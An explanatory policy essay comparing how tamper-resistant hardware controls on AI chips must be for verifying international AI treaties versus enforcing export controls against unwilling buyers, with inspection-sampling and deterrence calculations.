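# How tamper-proof AI chip controls must be: treaty partners compared with unwilling buyers

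## AI chips, the controls built into them, and the two settings

An AI chip is a specialised processor, usually a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit), that companies and governments use by the thousand to train and run large AI models. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in the chip, or attached to it, that reports how or where someone uses the chip, proves a fact about that use to an outsider, or limits it. Researchers have proposed two uses for such mechanisms. States that agree to limit AI development could use them to check each other's compliance, and a state that restricts exports could use them to keep some control over chips after they leave the country. In both cases, someone else physically holds the chip and may have good reason to open it and defeat the mechanism.

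### Why chips

Chips are physical objects, while data, algorithms and finished models are files that anyone with a copy can duplicate. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, bases the case for governing AI through chips on three properties of computing power: outsiders can detect it, sellers can withhold it, and regulators can count it.

Detection is possible because training a leading model takes a lot of hardware in one place. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, gave more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips as a typical number. Each chip draws hundreds of watts, so such a cluster needs tens of megawatts before cooling. Infrared imaging can pick up the waste heat of an undeclared data centre, but it can't show what the machines are for, and a big climate simulation uses power in much the same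 way.

Withholding AI chips works because so few firms make them. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Dutch firm ASML is one of a handful of suppliers of the machines that print them. Rules on these chips would also leave most of the electronics industry unaffected, because high-end data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2023.

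The arithmetic operations used to train an AI model can be counted, so a law can set a threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, and it puts extra duties on the developer. But developers report these figures themselves, and Ansari found no independent technical check on them in the EU, the US or the UK. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are mostly attempts to provide one.

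Controlling AI through chips may become harder with time. Startups have trained mid-sized models using machines on different continents, linked at ordinary internet speeds, which makes a training run harder to spot. China is also spending heavily to make its own advanced chips. Ansari thinks the period in which a few allied countries could put mechanisms into nearly all advanced chips is about as long as engineers would need to develop the better mechanisms.

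### What the mechanisms do

Attestation lets someone far away verify facts about a chip. A security module inside the chip generates two matching numbers, a private key that should never leave the chip and a public key that the owner can share with anyone. The chip takes a measurement, such as which firmware it is running, and signs it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the measurement came from that chip and that nobody altered it on the way. Google already uses on-chip features to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Attestation depends on keeping the private key secret, because an owner who reads it out can sign any statement in the chip's name.

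An operating licence is a renewable digital permission, separate from the paper licence that an export office grants. The issuer signs a permission for a fixed amount of work. The chip checks the signature, counts the work, and stops or slows down when the allowance runs out; in one design that Ansari describes, it drops to 1% of its normal performance. Each permission carries the identity number of one chip, so the owner can't copy it to another, and a serial number that must keep rising, so the owner can't reuse an old one. Intel already sells processors with certain functions that customers pay for a licence to unlock. The commercial version only has to deter customers who might skip a payment, a much milder problem than a government would face.

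Location verification means checking roughly where a chip is. An inspector can visit, or the owner can sign a declaration. The electronic version relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow the area down. Delaying the reply only makes the chip look further away, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assume the worst in that case. A more serious way to cheat is to copy the chip's private key into a decoy at the approved address, which then answers the challenges while the real chip works somewhere else.

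A compute counter records how much work a chip has done, in operations, clock cycles, energy or data moved to memory. It would be useful for a treaty that caps training runs, since such a cap is a number of operations. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia added them for debugging, and Ansari rates them as the weakest option against a determined owner because firmware can access them. Even with better hardware on each chip, an operator could spread a training run over thousands of chips and report accurate totals from only half of them, so the checker also has to establish which chips were connected to which.

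A sealed enclosure protects the other four. It is a case around the chip and its security parts, and its walls can hold a fine electrical mesh that detects drilling or cutting. If the mesh breaks, the electronics inside delete the keys, and without them the chip can't attest or, in some designs, even start. One proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), would put an open-source processor that checks agreed rules in the same enclosure as the AI chip. Enclosures also cause practical problems, because the chip's heat has to escape through the walls, technicians can't reach in to make repairs, and in a cluster of thousands of chips even rare false alarms would interrupt training. The mesh also needs a battery while the chip is being shipped or stored. An alternative is to derive the key from tiny manufacturing irregularities in the enclosure, so that damaging the wall destroys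 the key.

### Three kinds of tamper protection

Phone and computer makers have worked on chip security for decades, mostly to keep strangers away from the owner's data. With AI chip controls, the potential attacker is the owner, who has physical access to the chip for as long as an attack takes. O'Gara and colleagues expect that existing components will need new testing because they were designed to stop other attackers.

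Protection of this kind can be tamper-evident, tamper-resistant or tamper-responsive. A jam jar with a button in the lid is tamper-evident, because the button pops up once someone has opened the jar. The button doesn't stop anyone from opening the jar, and it helps only if the next person checks it. The equivalent on an AI chip would be a seal or casing that nobody can open and close again without leaving marks that an inspector can find quickly and cheaply.

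A hardened bicycle lock is tamper-resistant. A thief with an angle grinder will get through it, but will take longer, make more noise and spend more on tools, so many thieves will choose another bicycle. Chip designers can get a similar effect by burying the security parts in material that is hard to cut or dissolve.

Tamper-responsive protection makes what it guards worthless to whoever breaks in. Some cash boxes for security vans, for example, spray the banknotes with dye when a robber forces them open. An enclosure that erases a chip's keys when someone breaks into it does the same to the chip. One chip can combine all three kinds of protection, and the more ambitious designs do.

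"Tamper-proof" is the ideal, but the term is relative. O'Gara and colleagues use it to mean that tampering is impossible "within the capabilities and budget of any relevant threat actor", so whether a chip qualifies depends mostly on which actors count as relevant. The same chip might be tamper-proof against a cloud company that wants to dodge a reporting rule but easy for a national laboratory to tamper with.

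### A treaty partner and an unwilling buyer

Suppose two rival states sign a treaty that caps the number of operations either may use to train a model. Both declare their large data centres, where the chips sit in sealed enclosures with counters and send signed totals to the other state. A few times a year, foreign inspectors choose some racks, compare serial numbers and check the seals. On one visit, an inspector finds forty enclosures with a hairline cut along one edge. The totals from those chips look normal, and the hosts attribute the cuts to a cooling repair. But the treaty forbids anyone to open the enclosures, so the hosts are already in breach. The other state can demand an explanation, ask for more inspections or suspend its own compliance, even if it never learns what the chips computed.

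Suppose an American firm sells servers to a distributor in a third country, with paperwork for a local data centre. The distributor resells them to a company that the United States bars from having them, and they end up in that company's warehouse. The chips need a fresh operating licence every month and answer location checks. The company's engineers open the servers on the first day. No inspector will ever visit, and cutting a seal would break no agreement. The distributor has broken American law, and the US government may well say that the company has too, but the company never agreed to the restriction. Even a perfect record of the tampering would be useless to American officials, because it would be stored in a warehouse they can't enter. The restriction works only if the chips stay useless or slow despite the engineers' best efforts to bypass the controls.

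The state in the first story is a treaty partner, and the company in the second is an unwilling buyer. Some owners fall in between. A licensed owner, for example, has accepted checks on exported chips as a condition of sale and could be refused future sales if it cheated.

### Where things stand in December 2026

Only the export setting exists in law. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, has restricted the supply of advanced AI chips to China. It has since widened the restrictions, with some reversals. The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for chips that they know will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies more than a set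 amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that chips will be sent on from there. BIS (2026) said the purpose was to stop customers from renting access in third countries to chips they can't import.

All of this relies on paperwork and on sellers knowing their customers. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would move towards controls on the chip itself by requiring exporters to have a way to verify where their chips are.

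No treaty like the one in the story exists. Governments have issued joint statements on AI and signed voluntary accords, and the United States and China have moved a little closer on the subject this year. After a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Reports of that promise describe no way of checking it. Chips came up around the Shenzhen meeting as a trade issue. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent discussed which Nvidia chip China may buy under licence (the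 H200, and nothing better). Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, listed AI chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. As far as public reporting shows, no agreement between states requires verification on chips, and the US-China talks have not taken it up.

Experts also disagree on whether hardware checks between states could work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates ranging from feasible in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible. The estimates probably differ partly because people assume different attackers and different consequences for getting caught. A chip that no national laboratory can break would be very hard to build. A chip that no one can break without leaving a mark seems easier, and CNAS suggested in 2024 that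 this might be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. If so, a mechanism too weak to stop a smuggler's customer could still be strong enough to hold two governments to a treaty. The open questions are whether CNAS is right and how much weaker the treaty version could be.

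## Covert and open opponents, and the protection each calls for

A seal that shows tampering helps only against an owner who minds being caught. A treaty partner usually does, but a government can sign a treaty, admit inspectors and still cheat where it thinks they won't notice. According to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states would have extreme incentives to secretly evade a ban on superintelligence, especially if they believed others were doing so.

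Some technical work assumes that the consenting party has many ways to cheat. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the monitored operator controls its machines' workload, number formats, clocks and idle states, and may want to run undeclared work. The inspector sees only the reading of a power meter outside the chip, and the analysis assumes that nobody can forge that reading. In practice, someone would have to protect the meter from the operator, and the protection it needs depends partly on what the operator is willing to risk.

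### The covert adversary in cryptography

Cryptographers have a precise definition of an opponent who cheats but fears discovery. It comes from work on joint calculations between parties who don't trust each other. For example, two companies might want to learn which of them pays its staff more without showing each other their payrolls. They can exchange coded messages under a fixed set of rules, called a protocol, that reveals only the answer.

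Designers of secure computation protocols used to assume one of two opponents. A semi-honest opponent follows the rules but tries to learn extra facts from the messages it receives. A malicious opponent may do anything. Protocols that assume semi-honest opponents are fast but give weak protection, and very few of those that could withstand malicious opponents were efficient enough to use. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Aumann and Lindell proposed an opponent in between, the covert adversary, which will break any rule but doesn't want to be caught. They thought this described many companies, politicians and diplomats, for whom the embarrassment of being caught would be too damaging.

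The deterrence factor, ε, measures protection against covert opponents and is greater than 0 and at most 1. A protocol has a deterrence factor of ε if the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with a probability of at least ε. At ε = 1/2, a cheat may go undetected half the time and learn the other side's secrets.

Aumann and Lindell also showed how to build such a protocol. In the older protocol they adapted, one party prepares a scrambled copy of the calculation and the other runs it, trusting that it is the right calculation. In their version, the first party prepares two copies, and the second party opens one at random to check it and runs the other. If the first party has doctored one copy, the second has an even chance of opening it, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies, ε rises to 9/10. In the weakest form of the definition, the two-copy protocol takes only about twice the work of the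 older one. Inspectors who choose racks at random in a data centre rely on much the same logic.

Aumann and Lindell required a protocol to detect, with a set probability, cheating by any party. They rejected the simpler option of defining covert adversaries as parties whose messages look honest, because a party willing to run even a one-in-a-million risk of discovery would fall outside that definition, and the protocol would guarantee nothing against it. The probability has to apply to each attempt to cheat, because a party that cheats one time in a hundred can be caught at most one time in a hundred. An opponent who doesn't care about discovery is therefore as likely to be detected as one who does, but won't be deterred.

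Nargis and Hasan, in *Covert Adaptive Adversary Model* (2024), still used the deterrence factor in this sense, as a fixed minimum probability. But the idea applies imperfectly to chips. Aumann and Lindell's protocol may accuse a party only if that party cheated, but a seal can crack during shipping or repair, so a broken seal is evidence of cheating, not proof. The protocol also reports cheating while it is running, whereas an inspector may find a broken seal months after someone has finished using the chip.

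### CNAS's three contexts

In a 2024 CNAS report, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers made a similar distinction for AI chips. They use "adversary" for anyone who tries to defeat a mechanism on a chip, including a company that only wants to dodge a regulation. They describe three contexts, which O'Gara and colleagues later adopted. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and strongly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial context, they will spend substantial resources but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial context, they will spend very significant resources and don't care about being discovered.

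CNAS recommended introducing protection in stages. Chip firms could start with firmware updates that add a simple operating licence, as an extra precaution on exports that were going ahead anyway to places with a high risk of diversion. Tamper-evident chips would come next, for places that inspectors can visit occasionally. Later generations would move towards full tamper-proofing, reducing the need for inspections. In January 2024 CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security.

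The stages of protection correspond roughly to the contexts. Firmware might be enough against an owner who won't spend much, and tamper evidence against a covert one. Against an open one, only something close to tamper-proofing might be enough. But tamper evidence deters a covert owner only if inspectors will examine the chip. Without inspections, the designer of the seal might as well treat that owner as an open adversary.

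This is why CNAS treats export controls as the harder setting. It gave the export of controlled chips to China as an example of a more adversarial environment, and wanted substantial testing before anyone relied on the mechanisms there. It suggested that the Commerce Department grant export licences for different destinations based on a chip's security features, and that the government pay outsiders to find the weaknesses first.

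### Four uses of a sealed chip

In *Part II*, the technical volume of a three-part study of flexHEG, Petrie and Aarne (2025) considered who might attack a sealed AI chip in four situations. Onni Aarne also co-wrote the CNAS report, so the two works are not independent support for the distinction between covert and open adversaries.

Domestic oversight is the mildest case. A government regulates AI companies on its own territory, and Petrie and Aarne treat the companies as covert opponents. Because an employee might talk, a company would probably tell only a few trusted people about any tampering. If inspections are random, it would have to tamper with very few chips or do it very neatly. It might prefer methods it could deny, such as a firmware flaw it could claim not to have noticed or a generous reading of an ambiguous rule. But in a precedent Petrie and Aarne cite, dozens of Volkswagen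 employees worked on the modifications that let the company's cars pass emissions tests they should have failed, which suggests that the secret can spread beyond a few people.

In treaty verification, the state itself may be the one cheating. It could assign hundreds of specialists to the task, and its security services already know how to deceive other governments. It may also have helped design or manufacture the protection, and could have left a subtle weakness in it. Petrie and Aarne think it may be very difficult to defend against such weaknesses with confidence. They still assume that the state cheats covertly, because once it openly breaks the treaty, the other side knows it isn't complying and verification has no further purpose.

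Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, add that a treaty may require each state to prove its own compliance while it checks the other's. A state that cheats then has a partner watching for the same tricks it uses. Their analysis makes four pessimistic assumptions, including efficient training across scattered data centres and the use of AI for military and intelligence secrets. These assumptions make checking harder, but they don't make the other state more willing to have its cheating known.

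Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for verification, provided that nobody could tamper with a large number of chips unnoticed. But an enclosure records only physical interference. Someone who exploits a flaw in the firmware can leave the casing untouched and repeat the attack on every chip of the same type. Petrie and Aarne therefore want protection against non-physical attacks even where a treaty may allow a weaker casing.

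O'Gara and colleagues think the casing's protection against tampering may need to be unusually reliable, because secretly evading the rules could bring a company or a government large economic or military advantages. Even a covert state might accept a fairly high chance of discovery if the gain is big enough. Aumann and Lindell allowed for this, since they expected covert parties to weigh the risk of being caught against the benefit.

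Enforcing a treaty requires more secure hardware than verifying compliance. Verification gives other states a record of what a state has done, while enforcement is supposed to control what it does next, for instance by having its chips block any training run above an agreed cap. These controls must keep working even if the owner stops caring about the treaty. Petrie and Aarne therefore assume that the owner may attack them covertly or openly. A state acting openly could assign thousands of experts to look for weaknesses, then develop a routine for disabling the mechanism on one chip after another.

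Evidence of tampering doesn't help against a state that has already admitted to it. The enclosure has to be tamper-responsive, meaning that it permanently disables the chip before anyone can extract the keys or bypass the rules. Otherwise, a state could agree to a ten-year limit and remove it in the third year by drilling into the enclosure. This mechanism also creates a new danger, because a hostile state that planted a hidden weakness in it might be able to sabotage its rivals' chips.

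In the remaining situation, the defence of AI systems, the controls protect the chips' owner from a foreign spy or rogue employee who wants to steal a model. Breaking one chip might be enough for that, while getting round a cap on training could take thousands or millions of chips. A seal that only reveals the theft afterwards can't undo it, so the enclosure needs to destroy its secrets as soon as someone tampers with it, even if the thief badly wants to avoid being caught.

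### Capability and willingness to be caught

CNAS's three contexts combine how much attackers will spend with how much they fear discovery, and one rises as the other falls. Ansari sorts opponents by capability instead. Commercial firms trying to avoid licence costs or reporting duties mostly attack the software, and existing techniques such as signed firmware can, in principle, stop these attacks. Well-resourced non-state groups in countries that leave them alone can attack some chips physically. States have specialist laboratories that could defeat almost any individual chip. Commercial confidential computing, which keeps a cloud customer's data private from the cloud company, is mostly not designed to stop sophisticated physical attacks.

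Ansari doubts that a state could attack thousands of chips one at a time at a bearable cost, and worries more about a weakness inserted during design or manufacture that would affect a whole production run. Petrie and Aarne are less sure that attacking chips individually would cost too much. They think it depends on how often an attack works, what equipment it needs, and how long each chip takes.

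Ansari then sets a standard for each tier. For firms and non-state groups, defeating the mechanism should cost more than complying. For states, it is enough if the attack leaves evidence that inspectors can find, either on the chips or as inconsistencies in a registry. The standard for states demands less of the hardware, even though they are more capable, because Ansari has in mind a treaty signatory that attacks its own chips, and compares the checks with those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A state that never signed would leave the same evidence, but no inspector would be there to find it. So the standard for states depends on an assumption about their attitude, which a ranking by capability doesn't include.

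An opponent's capability is better treated separately from its willingness to be caught. Combining Ansari's tiers with the distinction between covert and open adversaries gives six types of opponent.

| Capability | Covert: wants to avoid discovery | Open: doesn't care about discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Company, mostly limited to software attacks | A developer hides a large training run from its regulator. Signed firmware, seals and audits may be enough. | A company runs smuggled servers in its own warehouse. The controls must work with nobody watching. |
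| Well-resourced group, able to attack some chips physically | A broker shows visitors a few chips and diverts the rest. Checkers need seals and a count of every chip. | A criminal network operates where the police ignore it. Defeating a chip must cost more than the chip is worth to it. |
| State, with specialist laboratories and perhaps a hand in manufacture | A treaty partner runs a secret programme. Checkers need seals that a national laboratory can't restore, random inspections and checks on manufacture. | A state has left the treaty, or never joined. The chips must disable themselves before its laboratories can defeat them. |

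CNAS's contexts run roughly from the top left of the grid to the bottom right, and the two stories in the previous section sit in the other corners. The company with the smuggled servers has fairly modest means and doesn't care whether its tampering is discovered, while the treaty partner has a national laboratory and cares a great deal. Opponents lower in the grid call for better-made protection. Those further to the right call for protection that stops the owner instead of informing someone else. A crude attacker who ignores the seal therefore calls for a different kind of protection from a highly skilled one who tries to restore it.

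The grid gives a clear answer only if each opponent stays in one position, and several likely opponents don't.

### Opponents who are hard to place

A company might secretly exceed a training cap in a state that means to keep the treaty. To its own government, which has police, courts and potential whistleblowers to help catch it, the company is a covert adversary with limited means. A foreign inspector who finds a cut seal can't tell whether the company acted alone or the government asked it to cheat and is ready to deny it. Because a state may be responsible, the seals have to be good enough to detect tampering by a national laboratory. The government's reaction afterwards may help to separate the two cases, since an innocent government should have less to lose than a guilty one by opening the company's records to inspectors.

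Petrie and Aarne also mention that a company could hide a few tampered chips by reporting them as "lost". A state could do the same. Hardware failures could make it believable that missing chips had broken or been scrapped. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100 chips, the work stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware issues caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. If a state declared 100,000 chips and reported half a percent of them lost each year, inspectors would lose track of 500 chips a year.

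Once an owner reports a chip lost, the other side can stop accepting signed statements from it, so the chip's keys lose most of their value. The hardware could still run undeclared work, and the state's engineers could practise on it until they could open an enclosure without leaving a mark. A treaty would need either a limit on losses, with losses above it probably treated as a breach, or a rule that inspectors see the remains of every failed chip. Finding any chip that slipped through would then be a matter for intelligence work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly separates the search for covert projects from checks on declared chips in its list of 28 ways to check limits on AI research.

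A smuggler is usually a covert adversary, because smugglers rely on false paperwork that the seller must keep believing if they want to place another order. A chip that reported its location could therefore hurt a distributor who wanted more stock. Fear of the law may be a weaker restraint, since CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* found that China's long history of smuggling American technology had rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. The smuggler's customer may never deal with the American seller, so location checks might deter the smuggler but have no effect on the customer. Since the customer ends up with the chip, an operating licence meant to make smuggled chips useless has to withstand an open adversary.

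Until a state announces its withdrawal from a treaty, it is a covert adversary at most, and its sealed enclosures give its partners useful information. Once it withdraws, it has the same chips and laboratories but no inspectors. Its partners lose what Harack and colleagues call cooperative verification, which needs the checked state to take part, and have only unilateral methods such as satellite images and espionage. The state may also have used its years of membership to quietly study the enclosures for a weakness to exploit after leaving.

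A state that announced its withdrawal from the treaty would still have useful chips. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that a generation of chips stays useful for developing leading models for 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation appears. If the treaty's mechanisms were meant only to give warning, the withdrawal would do little to undermine them, because the announcement is itself a warning. If they were meant to keep the cap in force for those remaining years, a tamper-responsive enclosure wouldn't be enough. It reacts only when someone opens it, and the state could go on using the chips as they are. The chips would also need an operating licence that only the other parties could renew, and would have to disable themselves if the state's engineers tried to remove the requirement.

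## Why a breakable mechanism may be enough between treaty partners

Modest hardware has its best chance with a state that stays in a treaty and cheats, if at all, in secret. CNAS and the flexHEG study both thought that tamper evidence might be enough to hold such a state to its word. Their reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Tampering with the mechanism breaks the treaty, whatever the chip does afterwards.
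2. Inspectors will probably find the tampering.
3. They will find it before the cheater has got much out of it.
4. Getting caught costs the cheater something it cares about.
5. So the mechanism doesn't have to defeat the owner's engineers. It only has to make secret cheating a bad bet.

Opening one sealed enclosure in an afternoon doesn't refute this argument, because a laboratory would have to open hundreds or thousands and reseal them without leaving marks. But the argument depends on all four premises, and each can fail.

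### A rule against opening enclosures

A cap on training runs doesn't by itself make it illegal to open an enclosure, so negotiators have to add that rule. Cold War arms treaties offer a precedent, because they contained promises about verification as well as weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 not to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of observation, but didn't define interference. In a 1979 treaty they agreed not to withhold telemetry, the data a missile sends back during a test flight, where that would impede verification. Each side still decided for itself which data it could encrypt. They didn't agree to stop encrypting telemetry and to hand over the tapes until the 1991 START treaty. From then on, an encrypted transmission was a breach even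 if the missile itself was legal.

A ban on opening enclosures would work the same way, but enclosures also crack by accident. If one in a thousand cracks each year, an honest country with 100,000 chips would have 100 cracked enclosures after a year, and inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have about a one in four chance of finding at least one. The treaty won't last long if the other side treats every crack as cheating, but if it ignores them, a real cheater can claim that its cracks were accidents too. Edward Ifft makes a related distinction in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (2014) between violations such as missed deadlines or mistakes in a declaration and those that affect the fundamental purpose of the agreement, which international treaty law calls material breaches.

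Negotiators could deal with much of this by requiring owners to report a damaged enclosure within a day or two and hand it over for examination. Failing to report damage would then be the violation, so an honest state could report all 100 of its accidents without breaching the treaty. A cheater that reported 1,000 cut seals would draw inspectors' attention to them, though it might hide a few dozen deliberate cuts among the real accidents.

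A rule about seals also doesn't cover chips that never had one. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third volume of the flexHEG study, point out that a state could secretly make AI chips without the mechanism, or stockpile them while they were still legal, and train forbidden models on those, which no enclosure, however strong, would prevent. A treaty would need a register of AI chips and of the factories that make them, and Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to look for any that are missing from it. For sealed chips that a state reports as lost, they suggest an operating licence that the other parties can refuse to renew, so that nobody can use them.

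### How many chips inspectors have to check

Inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips and secretly alters 1,000 of them, or 1%. Each randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of being sound, so the chance that 300 are all sound is about 0.99^300, or 5%. That leaves about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. The sample size needed depends mostly on the share of chips altered, and hardly on the size of the fleet as long as the fleet is much larger than the sample. As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence takes a sample of about three divided by the share altered.

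Inspectors will also miss some altered chips. If they recognise only half of the altered chips they check, the chance of finding one drops to about 78%, the same as if the state had altered only 0.5% of the fleet. Checking 600 chips brings it back to 95%. Up to a point, then, treaty partners can make up for a mediocre seal by inspecting more chips.

Random inspection stops working if the cheater gets good enough at hiding the tampering. Suppose the state's laboratory learns to open and close enclosures so neatly that only one attempt in a hundred leaves a detectable mark. Of the 1,000 altered chips, about ten would then be marked. A check of 300 chips would have only a 3% chance of finding one of them, and restoring a 95% chance would mean checking about a quarter of the fleet. If the laboratory has a method that never leaves a trace, inspectors could examine all 100,000 chips and find nothing.

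| What the cheater has done | Chips checked | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Altered 1%, all recognisable | 300 | 95% |
| Altered 1%, inspectors miss half | 300 | 78% |
| Altered 1%, inspectors miss half | 600 | 95% |
| Altered 0.1%, all recognisable | 300 | 26% |
| Altered 1%, one in a hundred leaves a mark | 300 | 3% |
| Altered 1%, none leaves a mark | Any number | 0% |

The enclosure must still meet a demanding specification. It may be fairly easy to open, but it must be very hard for a national laboratory with spare enclosures to practise on to open it a thousand times without leaving evidence.

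Extra visits improve detection less than calculated if inspectors keep missing the same thing. A colleague may notice a visible scratch that a tired inspector overlooked, but if the laboratory has found a glue that the inspectors' test can't detect, repeating the test won't help.

Inspectors also have to sample individual chips rather than whole racks. Suppose each rack holds 50 chips and the state has put all its altered chips into 20 of its 2,000 racks. Inspectors who open six racks at random check 300 chips but have only about a 6% chance of finding an altered one. The imaginary inspectors who found forty cut enclosures after choosing a few racks were therefore lucky.

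Inspecting a random sample of chips suits a treaty that caps training much better than one meant to keep a particular model secure. A thief might need to open only one chip, and a random check of 300 chips out of 100,000 has a 0.3% chance of including that chip. Rules on how someone adapts or uses a finished model fall in between. Aarne and Petrie expect that a cheater could start breaking these rules with a few chips but would need more to break them on a large scale.

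Aarne and Petrie apply the same method at the factory. They propose extensively testing about one in every thousand finished devices, including checking that the self-disabling mechanism works and imaging the chip in detail. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of catching at least one would be about 63%. They would also give each customer a random selection of devices, so that a state that had sabotaged one batch couldn't simply buy that batch.

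### Finding it in time

A treaty partner gains very little from learning in March about a forbidden training run that ended in January. Arms controllers have a standard for timely detection, called effective verification. *FMCT Verification* (Ford 2009) quotes the definition the American negotiator Paul Nitze gave in the 1980s during talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. If the other side went beyond the limits in any militarily significant way, the United States should find out in time to respond effectively and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". James Baker, as Secretary of State, later added that the United States should also be able to detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

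Nitze's standard allows some undetected cheating. According to Belcher (1988), *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, Nitze told the Senate that no regime could guarantee that the Soviet Union hadn't hidden a few missiles, but that it could keep a militarily significant secret force only "at great cost and risk". The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* explained that the Soviets couldn't test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without being seen, and that missiles nobody had tested or practised with would be of little use. New START, the last treaty between Washington and Moscow to limit long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that the two governments had not begun talks on a replacement.

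The CIA's reasoning only partly applies to AI. A secretly trained model is useful as soon as it is finished, and nobody can confiscate it once its owner has copied the file. Running the model for millions of users would take many more chips and make the cheater easier to catch, but a government might want the model only for a small team of weapons designers or AI researchers.

Whether inspectors catch a cheater in time also depends on how many chips it alters. Suppose the forbidden training run would take the whole fleet of 100,000 chips four days, and that the work divides evenly among chips. A state that alters 1,000 chips needs 400 days. If inspectors visit three times a year and check 300 chips each time, they will almost certainly find an altered chip well before the run ends. A state that alters 10,000 chips needs only 40 days, and there is about a 70% chance that three visits on random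 dates all miss that period. The next visit will almost certainly uncover the cut enclosures, but by then the state will have its model. Twelve visits a year on random dates would reduce the chance of missing the run to about 25%.

An enclosure that erases the chip's keys when someone cuts into it would catch fast cheating better than more inspections would. The chip could no longer sign its regular totals, so even with no inspectors on site, the other state would notice within a day or so that 10,000 chips had stopped reporting. To prevent that, the cheater would have to get past the enclosure's wire mesh without setting it off, which is probably harder than repairing a seal afterwards. A treaty meant to catch fast cheating therefore needs some tamper response, even if it only serves as an alarm.

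How quickly a violation must be discovered depends on what the treaty limits. Ford made this point about nuclear weapons. If China had 200 to 300 warheads, as he estimated in 2009, secretly producing material for another 30 wouldn't overturn the balance between large nuclear powers. In a world that had abolished nuclear weapons, the first hidden bomb would be militarily significant at once. An AI treaty that caps training near the current frontier is like the first case, because a run 10% over the cap would probably give a modest lead. A ban on superintelligence is more like the second, and might leave almost no margin for late discovery.

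Aarne and Petrie argue that if checks run in nearly real time, a cheater would have to win a decisive advantage within hours, which they didn't think plausible in April 2025. But these checks consist of signed reports from the chips, and a successfully altered chip will send reports that look normal. Cheating with such a chip could go undetected until an inspector finds evidence of the tampering, which may take months.

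### What a caught cheater loses

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought his colleagues in 1961 were worrying too much about detection. He had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of being found out won't deter a state unless it also expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. His article "After Detection—What?" added that a state might hope to discourage, circumvent or absorb the other side's reaction.

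A little algebra turns this into a condition. Let G be what a state gains from cheating if nothing happens to it. Let L be what it loses, compared with keeping the treaty, if the other side finds out and responds. Let q be the chance that both happen, discovery and response. On average, cheating brings

(1 − q) × G − q × L

and the state does better to keep the treaty when this is below zero. Rearranging gives

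q > G / (G + L).

q is the chance that tampering is discovered multiplied by the chance that the other government then responds. If inspectors have a 95% chance of finding the tampering but their government acts on only half of their findings, q is under 48%. The table shows how reliably the other government must respond for the treaty to deter cheating, at three of the detection rates from the sampling example.

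| Gain compared with loss | q must exceed | At 95% detection | At 78% detection | At 26% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss is nine times the gain | 10% | 11% | 13% | 39% |
| Loss is three times the gain | 25% | 26% | 32% | 96% |
| Equal | 50% | 53% | 64% | Impossible |
| Gain is three times the loss | 75% | 79% | 96% | Impossible |
| Gain is nine times the loss | 90% | 95% | Impossible | Impossible |
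| No loss at all | 100% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

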